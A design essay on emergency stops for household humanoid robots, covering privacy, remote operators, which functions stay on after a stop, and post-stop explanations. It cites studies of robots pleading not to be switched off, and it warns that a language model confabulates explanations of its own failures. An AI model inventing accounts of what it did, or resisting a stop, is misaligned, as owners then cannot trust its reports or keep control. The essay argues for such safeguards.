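Suppose a five-year-old girl is talking with the robot about her day while it unloads the dishwasher. Her father sees a knife in its hand swinging towards her and presses stop. If the stop also cuts the speaker, the robot falls silent mid-sentence. That could be dangerous if, for example, she hears "You can touch the pan" but not "once it has cooled." More often she will be puzzled or upset, and she may walk up to the robot, which is still holding the knife, to find out what is wrong.

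No published experiment seems to have tested exactly this, but two come close. Kahn and colleagues (2012) studied 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15, who each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by hidden operators. An experimenter then interrupted Robovie's turn in a game and put it in a closet, despite its objections. Most of the children said afterwards that Robovie was intelligent, had feelings and deserved fair treatment. Horstmann and colleagues (2018) told adults that they could switch off a small humanoid robot, Nao, after talking to it. Nao begged 43 of them not to. Thirteen left it on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people who heard no plea.

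Both robots protested, so the results are weak evidence about one that simply goes quiet. They are a good reason not to let a robot comment on being stopped, though people would probably hesitate less in an emergency than in a calm laboratory.

The closest real case is Moxie, a talking robot for children. In late 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working. Parents posted videos of their children crying, and the company wrote a letter to help families explain the loss. Those children were losing Moxie for good, whereas an emergency stop may last only minutes. There seems to be no comparable evidence for older people, though someone with dementia may well think a silent companion is ill or angry.

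A short fixed announcement would probably be better than silence or further conversation. The safety controller, not the language model, would play a recording such as "I have stopped. Please get a grown-up." A language model that kept talking might give bad advice if it had caused the fault, or persuade a child to twist the button back. Someone who pressed stop because the robot was insulting a guest would want it to be quiet, but could put up with a short recording. A light should also show that the robot has stopped, for people who can't hear.

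### The emotional-mode switch in China's draft standard

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. The standard would require a one-click control that turns off a robot's emotional mode, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua (周 and 张, 2026). Robots would have to indicate continuously that they are robots while switched on, and users would have to actively confirm any intimate physical contact. The standard would also limit excessive emotional companionship and forbid robots to induce emotional dependence.

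Stan (2026) reports in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the plan covers robots that work closely with people, for example in home care, elderly care and childcare. The manufacturers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard, and the public can comment from 3 to 9 December. The ministry is consulting on the plan to write the standard, not on finished clauses, so what counts as an emotional mode and whether the switch must be physical are still undecided. The same consultation covers eight other standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety, which seems more likely to cover emergency stops.

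The emergency stop makes the robot stop acting. Turning off the emotional mode lets it carry on folding the laundry, but without telling the grandfather how much it missed him. The emotional mode switch does not have to work within a second or override other functions, and it offers no protection from a moving arm. The two controls must therefore look different, so that a frightened visitor trying to stop the robot from walking towards a child does not turn off the emotional mode by mistake.

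The software should also keep them separate. Jang and colleagues describe how NEO remembers past conversations and adapts its replies. An emergency stop should leave those memories intact, or the grandfather could lose a companion because a guest panicked over a spilled drink. The emotional-mode switch could hurt him too. If his daughter used it from her phone, a robot that had called him by his nickname for a year might suddenly turn formal. It would be kinder to tell him beforehand and keep the robot's name and voice the same.

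An emergency stop is a poor way to withdraw consent to intimate contact. If a person changes their mind during a hug and presses the stop, the robot's arms may hold their position, which is right when the robot is carrying a pan of soup but leaves the person trapped. The robot needs a separate response to withdrawn consent, in which its arms open slowly, and saying "let go" should be enough to trigger it.

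China's science ministry issued separate guidelines on 30 November that come closer to describing an emergency stop. They call for ways for people to intervene and take control, so that they can suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). But the guidelines cover research and development, and set out principles rather than tests that a finished product has to pass.

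The ministries' rules on identification would be incomplete for a robot like NEO. Both ministries want people to know they are dealing with a robot, but when a remote operator is steering it, those people are also dealing with a person.

### What a remote operator can see and do

1X publishes few details about what owners can control while one of its employees operates NEO. The company offers remote supervision "at scheduled times", and lights on the robot's head, called ear rings, show its status, such as battery and attention. The product page does not mention a camera cover, a microphone switch or a way to interrupt the operator. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers its website and its contact with customers, but not the robot's cameras or remote sessions. The *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) refer to further terms of sale, which customers see only when they buy. Customers can get their deposit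 back until 14 days after 1X invites them to buy, so they should have time to read those terms first.

Owners use an app to decide when an operator may take control and for which tasks, according to The Jerusalem Post. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) adds that owners must approve any takeover and can mark areas as off limits, and that 1X can blur people in the operator's view.

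The ear rings also change colour while an operator is active, according to Unpublished. A guest would recognise this as a sign that someone is watching only if they knew what the colour meant.

It is also hard to predict how often a stranger would be watching. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, expects operators to do most of the work at first. 1X has not specified which functions will need them, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*.

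These controls are useful for planning a session, but a babysitter without the app needs a physical stop to end one immediately. In the soup scene, the operator may be lowering the pan towards the table when the owner presses the button. The operator's hands keep moving for a moment, but the robot must ignore them and follow its own stopping routine, keeping the pan level. The press has to take priority even if the operator was a second away from putting the pan down safely, because the owner can see the child and the operator may not. The operator's screen should show that someone pressed stop, so that the operator doesn't mistake it for a lost connection and try to reconnect.

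It is less clear whether the operator should still be able to see the room. An operator might notice that the child has crawled behind the robot's legs and warn the owner. After the Cruise crash, Koopman thought the taxi should have waited for its remote staff to look. But the owner may have stopthe robot because of the person watching or controlling it remotely. Australia's ABC News reported in 2024 that hackers had taken over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities. One owner in Minnesota saw in the app that a stranger was using the camera and the remote control. He changed the password and restarted the vacuum, but it soon moved again and a voice shouted racist abuse in front of his family.

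It would be better if the stop cut off the operator's control, video and sound together by default. Someone in the room could then press a separate button to let the operator see and talk again, while the motors stayed latched off. The same rule should apply to owners who steer the robot themselves. 1X advertises that owners can pilot NEO from anywhere in the world, and a controlling partner could use this to watch someone at home. If the person at home presses stop, the partner should lose the video as well as control, even if the partner paid for the robot.

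### Keeping the last seconds or ending the recording

A guest comes out of the bathroom in a towel, finds the robot in the corridor and presses stop because she wants the cameras off. She has no account in the app, and nobody asked her permission. A stop that halts only the motors makes things worse, because it leaves the robot standing still with its cameras pointing at her.

The father who saw the knife has the opposite interest, because finding out why the robot did not avoid his daughter requires a record of the seconds before the stop. After the Cruise crash, images from a side camera helped to show what the taxi's software had missed. Boston Dynamics' *Stretch Privacy Notice* describes service logs that contain raw sensor data, the robot's interpretation of that data and sometimes camera images. Stretch is a warehouse robot, but similar logs from a household robot could show whether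 its camera missed the girl or its software misjudged her position.

A compromise common in dashcams would suit the father. The robot keeps the last 30 seconds of recording in temporary memory, constantly overwriting older material. When someone presses stop, it saves those seconds in encrypted form, ends the recording and sends nothing to the manufacturer unless the household agrees. This would not suit the guest, who wants those 30 seconds erased.

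A separate privacy control could erase the temporary memory, while the emergency stop preserved it. People would have to know the difference, and a guest in a towel probably wouldn't. A carer who had just hurt the grandfather could also use the privacy control to destroy the evidence. To limit that loss, the robot could always keep a record, without pictures or sound, of its joint positions, the forces on its arms, the commands it received and the time of each press. Saved images could stay locked on the robot for a few days and then be deleted automatically unless someone reported an injury. The guest would still have to trust the household for those days. China's planned standard would also require robots to delete data within set time limits.

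An emergency stop cannot retrieve footage that has already left the house. Sandoval (2026), in *What The Rise Of Home Humanoid Robots Means For Privacy*, writes that 1X records remote sessions so the robot can learn from them. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports a survey of the site's WhatsApp followers about a robot that learns from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 340 called it awful and a total breach of privacy, 48 were happy with the training, and 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the results may not represent the public.

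If the robot kept session recordings at home for a day before uploading them, a stop during the session could still prevent the upload.

### Hardware and software switches

A hardware switch breaks the circuit to a camera or microphone, or slides a cover over the lens. A software switch is a setting in the robot's computer. Unlike a cover, software can blur faces, or listen for a fall without storing any speech. But it can fail if the computer has a fault or a hacker controls it, and nobody in the room would be able to tell.

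Even an unlit indicator light does not prove that a camera is off. In 2014, Brocker and Checkoway at Johns Hopkins University reprogrammed the webcam in older MacBooks to film with its light off, although Apple had wired the light to come on whenever the camera was active.

People can see when a camera lens is covered. Microphones can't be blocked this way because tape only muffles them, so a switch has to cut the power to all of them (NEO has four). A light on the same circuit, with no software in between, could show whether they have power.

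On a walking robot, however, a camera cover creates a physical hazard. NEO's specifications list two cameras and no other sensor that detects obstacles at a distance, so covering them mid-step would probably leave it blind. Closing the cover should therefore trigger a protective stop. With the cover closed, the robot could not check that the floor was clear before sitting down, so it would have to stay standing under power until a person checked. A switch that halted the robot first and closed the cover a second later would be safer, but it would need a motor or spring to close the cover, and that could jam.

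Some robots can't work without recording. Embodied (2024) warned that MoxiePro, a version of Moxie for professionals, would stop working if parents refused its data collection, because it relied on processing audio and video. A guest who wants privacy from such a robot has to ask the family to do without it, and many guests would be too polite to ask.

The microphone switch poses the hardest choice for the household in the soup scene. If a guest turns the microphone off for a private conversation, no software can turn it back on, so even a hacker can't use it to listen in. But while it is off, the robot won't hear if the grandfather falls.

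## What must keep working after a stop

Someone who presses the emergency stop to protect a child probably isn't thinking about whether the robot can still hear a fall, whereas someone who switches off its microphones knows that it can't. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop must not impair other protective functions, such as releasing trapped people or suppressing fires. The standard doesn't include household equivalents, so each manufacturer has to write its own list of functions that must keep working.

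### From the factory to the home

Opentrons' *Emergency Stop Pendant* could serve as a model for household robots. It lists what each part of the Flex, a laboratory robot that moves small amounts of liquid between containers, does when someone presses stop. Brakes keep the pipettes and the gripper from falling, and the gripper's jaws keep their force so that they don't drop anything. Heating stops. The fan and ultraviolet lights in the air-filter unit keep running, though the lights go off if someone opens the door. People can move the tool-carrying frame sideways by hand. A red light and a message on the touchscreen show that the robot has stopped.

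A household robot's brakes and balance must keep working after a stop, because the stop would be dangerous without them. The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces its general stopping rules with separate ones for a machine's travelling function. Where safety requires it, a driver must be able to stop a self-propelled machine with a fully independent emergency device, even if the main brake has failed or has no energy. A wheeled robot could meet such a rule with a spring brake, but a walking robot could not, because it needs power to stay upright.

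A trapped person must be able to get free while the stop stays latched. Under ISO 13850, releasing trapped people is a protective function, so a command that only opens the gripper should be compatible with the latch. The gripper also needs a mechanical release in case the battery is flat.

People may also have to move the robot, for example if it has stopped in the hall during a fire. ISO's 2024 draft for service robots has a clause on moving a robot in emergency situations. Powered wheelchairs usually have levers that disconnect the motors from the wheels so that a helper can push the chair. The levers also disable the motor brakes, so the chair can roll away on a slope. A humanoid has no wheels to free, so a helper may have to drag it. Dragging a 30-kilogram robot across a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4 takes about 118 newtons, roughly the force needed to lift 12 kilograms. Most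 adults could do that, but many 85-year-olds could not.

The circuit that disconnects overheating or overcharged battery cells has to work whether the robot is running, stopped or switched off. The Machinery Regulation also requires an easily accessible way to disconnect a mobile machine's battery. On a household robot, this disconnect should be separate from the stop button, because it would cut power to balancing and to any alarm on the same supply.

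Smoke alarms, fall alarms and emergency calls should keep working after a stop because they protect people without moving anything. The Machinery Regulation requires that nobody can disable a machine's warning devices unintentionally and that, where safety depends on them, the operator can tell when they have failed. The rule covers warnings about the machine, but it would also suit smoke and fall alarms. The display needs power too, because people can't otherwise tell a robot latched in a stop from one waiting for its next chore.

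### How hoists and lifts treat the person inside

A patient hoist lifts a person in a sling, for example from a bed to a wheelchair. If an emergency stop disabled every function, the person could be left hanging. Guldmann's *Quick Guide* describes a ceiling hoist that a helper stops with one pull on a red strap. After that, only emergency lowering works, which the helper activates with a prolonged pull on the same strap. If the electrics fail, the helper can open the side cover and turn a handle that slowly lowers the hoist, according to Guldmann's *GH3 trouble shooting sheet* (2020).

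*Emergency lowering* describes another hoist, which lowers the person only while a helper holds down a red button. The button cannot raise the person, and the hoist beeps until the helper lets go. After a stop, a robot that supports people could likewise allow movement in only one direction, while a helper holds a button, with a sound to alert people nearby.

However, emergency functions can lack the usual safeguards. Invacare warns that the straps of its Robin hoist do not stop automatically at their full length during emergency lowering, so the helper has to stop lowering in time. Invacare also tells users to have the hoist serviced before using it again.

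Emergency lowering is simpler for the hoist than for a robot with its arm around the grandfather's back. Lowering someone in a sling is usually safe once a bed or chair is underneath, and the helper can check that first. The robot may be unable to tell whether its arm is crushing him or holding him up, so emergency lowering is suitable only in positions for which the manufacturer has established a safe direction of movement, such as when he is above a chair.

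Passenger lifts offer a precedent for keeping communication working after a stop. The EU's Lifts Directive requires a two-way link between the car and a rescue service, and the link must work without the normal power supply.

### A test for retained functions

Neither the hoist manuals nor ISO 13850 contains a general rule for choosing retained functions. A manufacturer could keep a function working after a stop only if it meets four conditions:

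1. Losing the function could injure someone before another person is likely to step in.
2. The function involves no new spending and no free movement. A movement that a person controls by holding a button is acceptable.
3. The function is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly.
4. The function runs separately from the part that may be faulty, which usually means separately from the AI model and its computer.

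The test also applies to functions other than the stop. Balancing would fail it, because the software is complicated and runs on the robot's own computer, but balancing has to continue after a stop because the robot could otherwise fall on someone.

**Fall detection** protects people and doesn't require the robot to move or spend money. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* reports that ordinary reporting in a care facility, including what staff saw and heard, captured only 28.4% of the falls that video confirmed. Some of the missed falls may have been minor, since patients had sometimes recovered before staff arrived. But it is hard to build a fall detector that is both simple and accurate. One that reacts to any loud thud is easy to test but would call for help whenever someone dropped a saucepan. Better detectors rely on learned patterns.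 *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* describes one, based on wearable sensors, that caught 92% of falls and raised 0.65 false alarms a day, or about nine every two weeks, although its developers had only 270 seconds of fall data.

It is probably best to judge a fall detector's simplicity by what it can do, not by how it recognises a fall. If it can only start a call to one fixed number, its worst errors are a needless call and a missed fall, and a missed fall is no worse than having no detector. Such a detector should stay on after a stop if it has its own microphone and processor. If it runs on the same computer as the AI model, it doesn't qualify to stay on, and the household needs another alarm.

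**Medicine reminders** could keep running after a stop, since they need only a clock and a list, and a missed insulin dose can be dangerous. The robot could sound a chime at the usual time and play "Please check the medicine list", without naming a drug or a dose until an adult has confirmed the schedule. The owner may have pressed stop because the robot was handing the grandfather the wrong tablets, and if the AI model had also changed the schedule, a more specific reminder would repeat the mistake.

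**Door unlocking** can affect how soon help arrives. *The Personal Emergency Response System as a Technology Innovation* lists being unable to let helpers in as one reason people don't use their alarms. But a hacked robot that could still unlock the door after a stop could let in a burglar. The stop should therefore disable this ability, and the lock should work without the robot. People inside should be able to open the door by hand, and the alarm centre or a neighbour can have a key or code.

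**A call to relatives** can keep working after a stop if a person starts it with a button, the numbers are fixed and a separate phone module makes the call. It should be disabled if the AI model decides whom to call and what to say, since a faulty model could frighten relatives or give them false information.

**Fetching an inhaler** is the hardest case. Suppose the grandmother is having an asthma attack and the robot is bringing her inhaler when a visitor, startled by its speed, presses stop. Halting the delivery could kill her, but allowing it to continue would let the robot keep walking through the flat after someone has pressed stop. The visitor may also have seen a toddler that the robot missed.

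The robot should stop, even though the attack is a specific danger and the danger from the robot may be imaginary. The robot has no reliable way to compare the two, and a stop it could overrule for a good enough reason would no longer be an emergency stop. It can still play a recorded message that it is holding medicine, and its fingers should open when someone pulls on the inhaler. Neither will help the grandmother if she is alone, so she should have a second inhaler within reach, and the manufacturer should not present the robot as a substitute for one.

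### The case against any exceptions

The best argument against keeping some functions on after a stop is that each one gives a faulty robot, or someone who has hacked it, a way to keep acting. Fall detection needs a live microphone, and an emergency call needs a speaker and a network connection. With these, a hacker could listen to a family and shout at them. The list of exceptions might also grow, because a manufacturer that wanted to keep collecting video could call it safety monitoring. A stop without exceptions is also easier to explain to a babysitter and much easier to test.

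One reply is to fix the list before the robot is sold, publish it and prevent the AI model from adding to it. The Machinery Regulation similarly limits what people can do when they supervise autonomous mobile machines remotely. The supervisory function may only let them stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position and state, and only while they can see its movement and working area. A short list also lets an outside tester try everything that remains possible after a stop. But the list offers little protection if an intruder controls the computer that enforces it.

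Separate hardware would be a stronger safeguard. The alarm could have its own microphone, battery and mobile connection in a sealed module inside the robot, with no link that could carry commands to the motors. The main computer could not switch the module off or make it call anyone. This would cost more, and the robot would still have a microphone that stays on after a stop, which some guests would dislike.

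The most convincing solution is to move the alarms out of the robot. Smoke detectors work better on the ceiling because smoke rises. A fall sensor in the bedroom keeps working there, while a robot stopped in the kitchen may not hear a fall through two closed doors. If every alarm were independent of the robot, the stop could have far fewer exceptions.

Independent alarms also fail. As the UK moves its telephone network from analogue to digital lines, some calls from older alarms fail or arrive distorted. Centre for Care's *On hold* (2025) cites estimates ranging from 2.3% to 11% of calls. If a household had two alarms that each failed 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would fail about once in 400 attempts. Two alarms on the same broadband router don't offer that protection, because one power cut can disable both.

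### Do people use the alarms they have?

Many people who own a personal alarm don't use it when they need it. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90, most of them in Cambridge, for a year. They recorded 141 falls in which the person was alone, could not get up and had some form of alarm. In 80% of these falls, the person did not use it. Thirty-eight of the falls left someone on the floor for over an hour, and only one of those people had used the alarm.

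The reasons varied. One person had taken off the pendant for bed and left it on the bedside table, then spent the night on the floor. Another was wearing the pendant but feared that using it would lead to a hospital stay. A third pressed it but got no response because of a power cut the day before.

Of the 28 falls in which someone used an alarm, only one or two led to more than an hour on the floor. This doesn't prove that the alarm shortened the wait, because people who remember to press a button may also be in better health. Severe cognitive impairment was the only characteristic that predicted a long wait on the floor, which is a reason to prefer alarms that work without a button press.

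Dementia makes the problem worse. *Access to, use of, and experiences with social alarms* (Puaschitz, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2023) reports on a Norwegian trial in which 51 people with dementia had an alarm at home after two years. Their carers said that 23.5% of the alarms were not in use. In 19 earlier interviews, about half of the people with dementia did not know they had an alarm.

Two smaller studies suggest that use varies widely. In *Self-Reported Health, PERS, and Social Care Use in Older Adults*, Zahradka, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that 20 people at high risk of falls wore their pendants on a median of 68% of days. *Fall incidents unraveled* analyses video of 26 falls by three frail people. They used an alarm after 14 of the falls, on average 70 seconds later. Staff were nearby, which may have made calling seem more worthwhile.

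False alarms are the opposite problem. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* (Janovský, Maška and Hána, 2024) covers two years of records from 216 Czech users with an average age of 84. Of 4,409 alarms, 55.3% were accidental and only 16.6% required the monitoring centre to act.

Zoellick, Lech and colleagues (2025), in *Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service*, gave 181 people in and around Berlin motion sensors and a necklace that detected falls. In a year the system produced 1,897 alarms. Half were accidental, and 22 were real emergencies. The necklace or the sensors triggered 72% of the accidental alarms automatically. Participants did not have significantly fewer hospital stays or emergency contacts than 708 similar people without the system, though they made little use of it.

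None of these studies involved a robot. The findings on false alarms from automatic sensors probably apply best to robots, since a robot that listens for falls would also mistake other noises for them. The figures on accidental presses apply poorly, because people lean on a pendant in their sleep but only walk past a robot. Reluctance to use a pendant is relevant to a robot's call button. It is less relevant to the stop button, because stopping a robot that is about to hit a child doesn't feel like asking for help.

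### Pressing stop to silence a call for help

An emergency stop should leave an emergency call running, and it should not prevent anyone from starting one. Otherwise, an abuser could use the stop to keep a victim from getting help. For example, if a carer pushes a grandfather and the robot starts calling the alarm centre after he falls, the carer could end the call by pressing stop.

People still need a way to end false alarms, and the alarm centre is a better place for it than the robot. In a British trial described in TSA's *Award-winning AI triage pilot resolves over half of alarm calls* (2026), an AI voice agent asked callers twice whether they were safe before closing a call. It passed the call to a human operator if it heard distress, got no answer or was uncertain. The agent closed 245 of 446 calls, and the three companies behind the trial report no missed emergencies. With a sample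 this small, the true rate of missed emergencies among closed calls could still be as high as about 1.2%.

The carer could also tell the agent calmly that everything was fine. In the trial, calls from people with known safeguarding concerns go directly to a human operator, which helps only if someone has already noticed the abuse. When a fall alarm comes from a robot that someone has just stopped, the operator should ask to speak to the grandfather himself, and send someone if that isn't possible.

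It is harder to decide whether the robot should show that the call is still running. If the carer can see that it is, the grandfather may be in more danger. If the robot hides the call, people can no longer trust a robot that appears to have stopped, and a controlling partner could use a hidden call to eavesdrop. A visible call seems the better default for a product sold to everyone. A victim could perhaps arrange a silent alarm with a support service, on a device the abuser doesn't manage. No design will protect someone from an abuser who can smash the robot or unplug the router.

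### Should the stop itself call someone?

An automatic call for help could protect someone who presses stop while alone and hurt, perhaps with a hand caught in the gripper. But most people who press the button will only want the robot to stand still, and a call each time would give them a reason to hesitate, as fear of hospital did for one person in Fleming and Brayne's study.

Relatives would also tire of the calls. *Renegotiating autonomy and safety* (Detels, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 older adults with monitoring systems at home for more than a year. Some unplugged a sensor mattress after false alarms woke them and called their children. One participant wanted the alarm to sound at home without calling their son, because they could call him themselves. Carers in *Acceptability of Wearable Digital Devices for Remote Continuous Mobility Monitoring* expected oversensitive devices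 to make them more anxious.

A stopped robot could instead play "Do you need help?" and call if someone says yes or presses the call button. Silence alone should not trigger a call, because the owner may have carried the child into another room. The robot should call without being asked only if there is also a sign of injury, such as a fall, strong pressure on the gripper that doesn't ease, or a collision with a person just before the stop. These triggers would need testing in homes, because a gripper closed on a full bin bag might be hard to tell from one closed on a hand.

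### Halt, keep or ask

The table applies the test to a household robot's main functions. "Ask" means the function waits for a person's decision. The entries are design proposals, except for the protective functions that ISO 13850 already covers.

| Function | After a stop | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, carrying and fetching, including medicine | Halt | A person can take the object out of the robot's hand |
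| New purchases and ordinary messages | Halt | None |
| Unlocking doors | Halt | The lock opens by hand from inside, and helpers have their own key or code |
| Brakes, balance and grip on a load | Keep | Until the robot is in a posture that needs no power and someone has taken the load |
| Releasing a trapped person | Keep | The release works only on a person's command and has a mechanical backup |
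| Battery protection and smoke alarm | Keep | Both work without the main computer |
| Emergency calls | Keep | A separate phone module calls fixed numbers |
| Light or display showing the stop | Keep | It has power for as long as the stop is latched |
| Fall detection | Keep | Only on separate hardware; otherwise the robot announces that it has ended |
| Lowering a supported person | Ask | Someone holds the control, and there is a chair or bed underneath |
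| Medicine reminders | Ask | A neutral chime sounds until an adult confirms the schedule |
| Calling relatives about the stop | Ask | The robot calls unasked only if there are signs of injury |

In the soup scene, the grandfather is in his bedroom when the owner presses stop. If the robot has a separate fall detector, the detector keeps working, but it has to pick up sound from the kitchen, perhaps through a closed door. The family should therefore have fall sensors in his bedroom and bathroom that connect to an alarm centre without going through the robot. If they rely on the robot alone and its detector runs on the same computer as the AI model, the stop also turns off the detector. The robot then has to say aloud that it is no longer monitoring him, and someone needs to check on him once the child is safe.

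## Telling the owner what happened

A robot that can no longer hear falls has to say so at once, but the owner also needs to know about the pan, the groceries and the remote operator. ISO's 2024 draft for service robots has clauses on information for users about restarting, autonomous decisions and people's awareness of the robot. Its table of contents lists no clause on explaining a particular stop, so each manufacturer has to decide what the robot tells people and in what order.

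### Six questions, with danger first

An explanation after a stop should answer six questions. The answers below are for the soup scene, in a household where the fall detector runs on the same computer as the AI model, so both have stopped.

| Question | Answer in the soup scene |
|---|---|
| Is the robot safe to approach? | For an adult, with care: it is standing still but holding hot soup |
| What needs attention now? | The child beside the robot, then the grandfather, because fall detection is off |
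| What stopped? | Walking, shopping, messages, fall detection and the remote operator's access |
| What is still on? | The motors that keep the robot upright and the pan level |
| What was left unfinished? | Serving the soup, an unpaid €60 order and an unsent message |
| What caused the trouble? | Unknown |

The order depends on how soon a missing answer could hurt someone. A parent who doesn't know the pan is hot could be scalded within seconds, but the groceries can wait until the child is safe. The cause comes last because the owner doesn't need to know it to move the child and take the pan.

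Finding the cause can also take a long time. When a robot arm moved towards a dancer's leg, Benford and colleagues needed a lengthy debriefing to understand the incident. The soft furniture that the team had added for safety may have contributed by making it harder for the dancer to get away.

When the cause of the stop is itself dangerous, such as an overheating battery, the message should start by telling the owner to leave the room. The explanation of how the battery failed can come later.

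A short first message will leave things out, and the robot may have to correct it. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that being ready to repair a misunderstanding quickly could be better than trying to be fully accurate at first. That work didn't concern emergencies, so the order proposed here is a design judgement.

### What the stop record contains

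The robot can answer these questions only if it keeps a stop record, a stored account of what it was doing when stopped, what halted and what did not. The components that carry out the stop should write this record. The safety controller would enter when the stop button was pressed, the robot's posture and the state of its grip, and the service that holds the payment permissions would enter the state of each order. The AI model could read the record but not change it.

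The record should include what the sensors measured as well as what the software commanded. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) staged a failure in which a robot did not fully close its gripper, missed a puzzle piece and kept moving as if it were holding the piece. A record of commands alone would show the piece in the gripper. With the same kind of record, a kitchen robot might tell its owner that it was holding a pan when the pan had fallen to the floor.

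*Skeptic* (2026) gives some evidence that such details matter. In one case, a robot's hand stopped short of a bowl and closed without gripping it, and the AI agent reviewing the attempt wrongly concluded that grasping the bowl was impossible. Adding a log of the robot's actions and where the objects ended up raised the system's score from 70.1% to 80.8%. In a version with other improvements, the score was 86.9% with the objects' end states in the log and 83.6% without them.

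Each entry also needs a time and a status, such as "confirmed" or "unknown". If the shop hasn't yet replied about a payment, the status should be "unknown", and the robot should update it when the reply arrives.

### Do explanations help people who are not engineers?

In an early study, *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested whether explanations helped people understand a robot's failure. They showed 70 people animations of a simulated robot that failed to move objects, such as a milk carton, from a table to a kitchen counter. One group got no explanation. The other four read which action had failed, either alone or with the cause, the last successful action, or both. Participants then had to identify the cause of the failure and a solution.

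People who read the cause ("because the object is hidden from view") improved more on both tasks than people who got no explanation. Explanations that also included the last successful action worked best, especially for faults inside the robot that nobody could see. But the participants only had to name a solution, not carry it out.

In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) had 55 people fill shelves together with a real robot, which sometimes failed and asked for help. When the robot could not reach the right shelf, its shortest request was "Place it for me." Only 18% of the people who heard this in the first round put the object where it belonged, compared with 61% of those who heard the most detailed version, which mentioned the shelf the robot could not reach.

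More detail did not always help. When an object was too heavy for the robot, 82% of people succeeded with the shortest explanation, 55% with the middle one and 97% with the longest. The groups given the shortest and middle explanations had only 11 people each, so the dip may be due to chance. Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly in the first round, even though success did. A manufacturer therefore can't tell whether a message works by asking owners whether they like it.

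People also need words that they can match to what they see. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, had people act on a robot's written help requests in a browser game. Only some players saw labels or other reference information. On 321 requests that both groups received, those players succeeded 77% of the time and the rest 60%. The gap was widest when players had to connect robot parts with invented names such as "Vornak". Players without labels did better when the request also described a part's colour or shape. A household robot should therefore refer to "the yellow lever under my left arm" rather than "the brake release".

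Most of the players who named their field were in computing, engineering or robotics, so ordinary owners might do worse. The difference between the two groups was also no longer statistically significant when Ekpo and colleagues compared each player's overall success rate.

Tabatabaei and colleagues studied trust by having 54 people solve six puzzles with a one-armed robot that failed in three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or missed its grip. Afterwards it either said nothing, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the mistake. When it named a misplaced or missed piece, it also corrected the error. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure.

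When the robot misplaced or missed a piece, people trusted it more if it acknowledged a problem than if it said nothing. Naming the exact mistake had no significant advantage over a vague acknowledgement. A larger study might find one, but the result is encouraging for cases where the robot has to tell its owner that it can't identify the cause. After a freeze, which looks most like an emergency stop, none of the responses made a significant difference.

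*Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) summarises a comparison in which emotional, apologetic responses improved trust and reduced frustration, explanations improved understanding, and a combination of the two worked best. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that expressive apologies only partly restored people's belief in a robot's competence.

That partial recovery of trust may be a good thing after an emergency stop. Most of these experiments treat higher trust as a success, but an owner should not trust a robot with a faulty camera just because it apologised nicely. The explanation should help people respond correctly, and it doesn't need to restore their trust before someone has found the fault.

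None of these experiments tested a stop that the user triggered. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) comes closest. In it, 11 students supervised a simulated robot collecting objects from shelves and could interrupt it to take over with a joystick. Their trust averaged 7.37 on an 11-point scale after the robot succeeded, 6.6 after it failed and 6.17 after they interrupted it. The robot never explained anything, and low trust may have led to the interruptions rather than resulted from them.

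In the experiment by Das and colleagues, the robot's software marked the failed action as an error, so the robot had something to explain. But when an owner presses stop because the robot is walking towards a child, the software may not have registered an error.

### A fluent account can be wrong

If asked why the robot walked towards the child, a language model could still answer, for example, "I was making room for the chair behind me." It would compose this answer afterwards, from whatever text and images it received. The model may have chosen the chore, but the walking software controls the individual steps, and the model has at best limited insight into the calculations behind either. Its answer would sound equally plausible whether the real cause was a smeared camera, a wrong map or a command from the remote operator.

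*Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) describes an in-vehicle robot that used a language model to answer unexpected questions. When people asked why it was there, it consistently made up details about the experiment and the researchers. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2025) warns that a model may invent connections between sensor readings to justify its conclusion, and that people may then rely on it too much.

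A model that checks the facts first can still be wrong. *RAIDER* (2025) gave a language model tools for checking the scene, and the model's explanations were correct 88.8% of the time. In 3% of all cases, the model had the information it needed but still reached the wrong conclusion.

An older model that Das and colleagues trained on the robot's internal data chose the right explanation 82% of the time in an unfamiliar office. It often confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to other objects. An owner who believed the wrong explanation might push the object nearer when it needed more space around it.

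Today's models would probably do better in all these tests. But the researchers had staged the failures, so they could check the answers against known causes, while a family has no way to tell which explanation is wrong.

The alternative is fixed wording that software fills in from the stop record. *Generating Explanations of Action Failures in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Thielstrom, Roque and colleagues, 2020) similarly defines a set of failure types for a robot to explain. After an emergency stop, the safety controller could choose from a short list of tested sentences. If the record showed a closed grip during the activity "carrying hot liquid", the robot would play "I am holding something hot."

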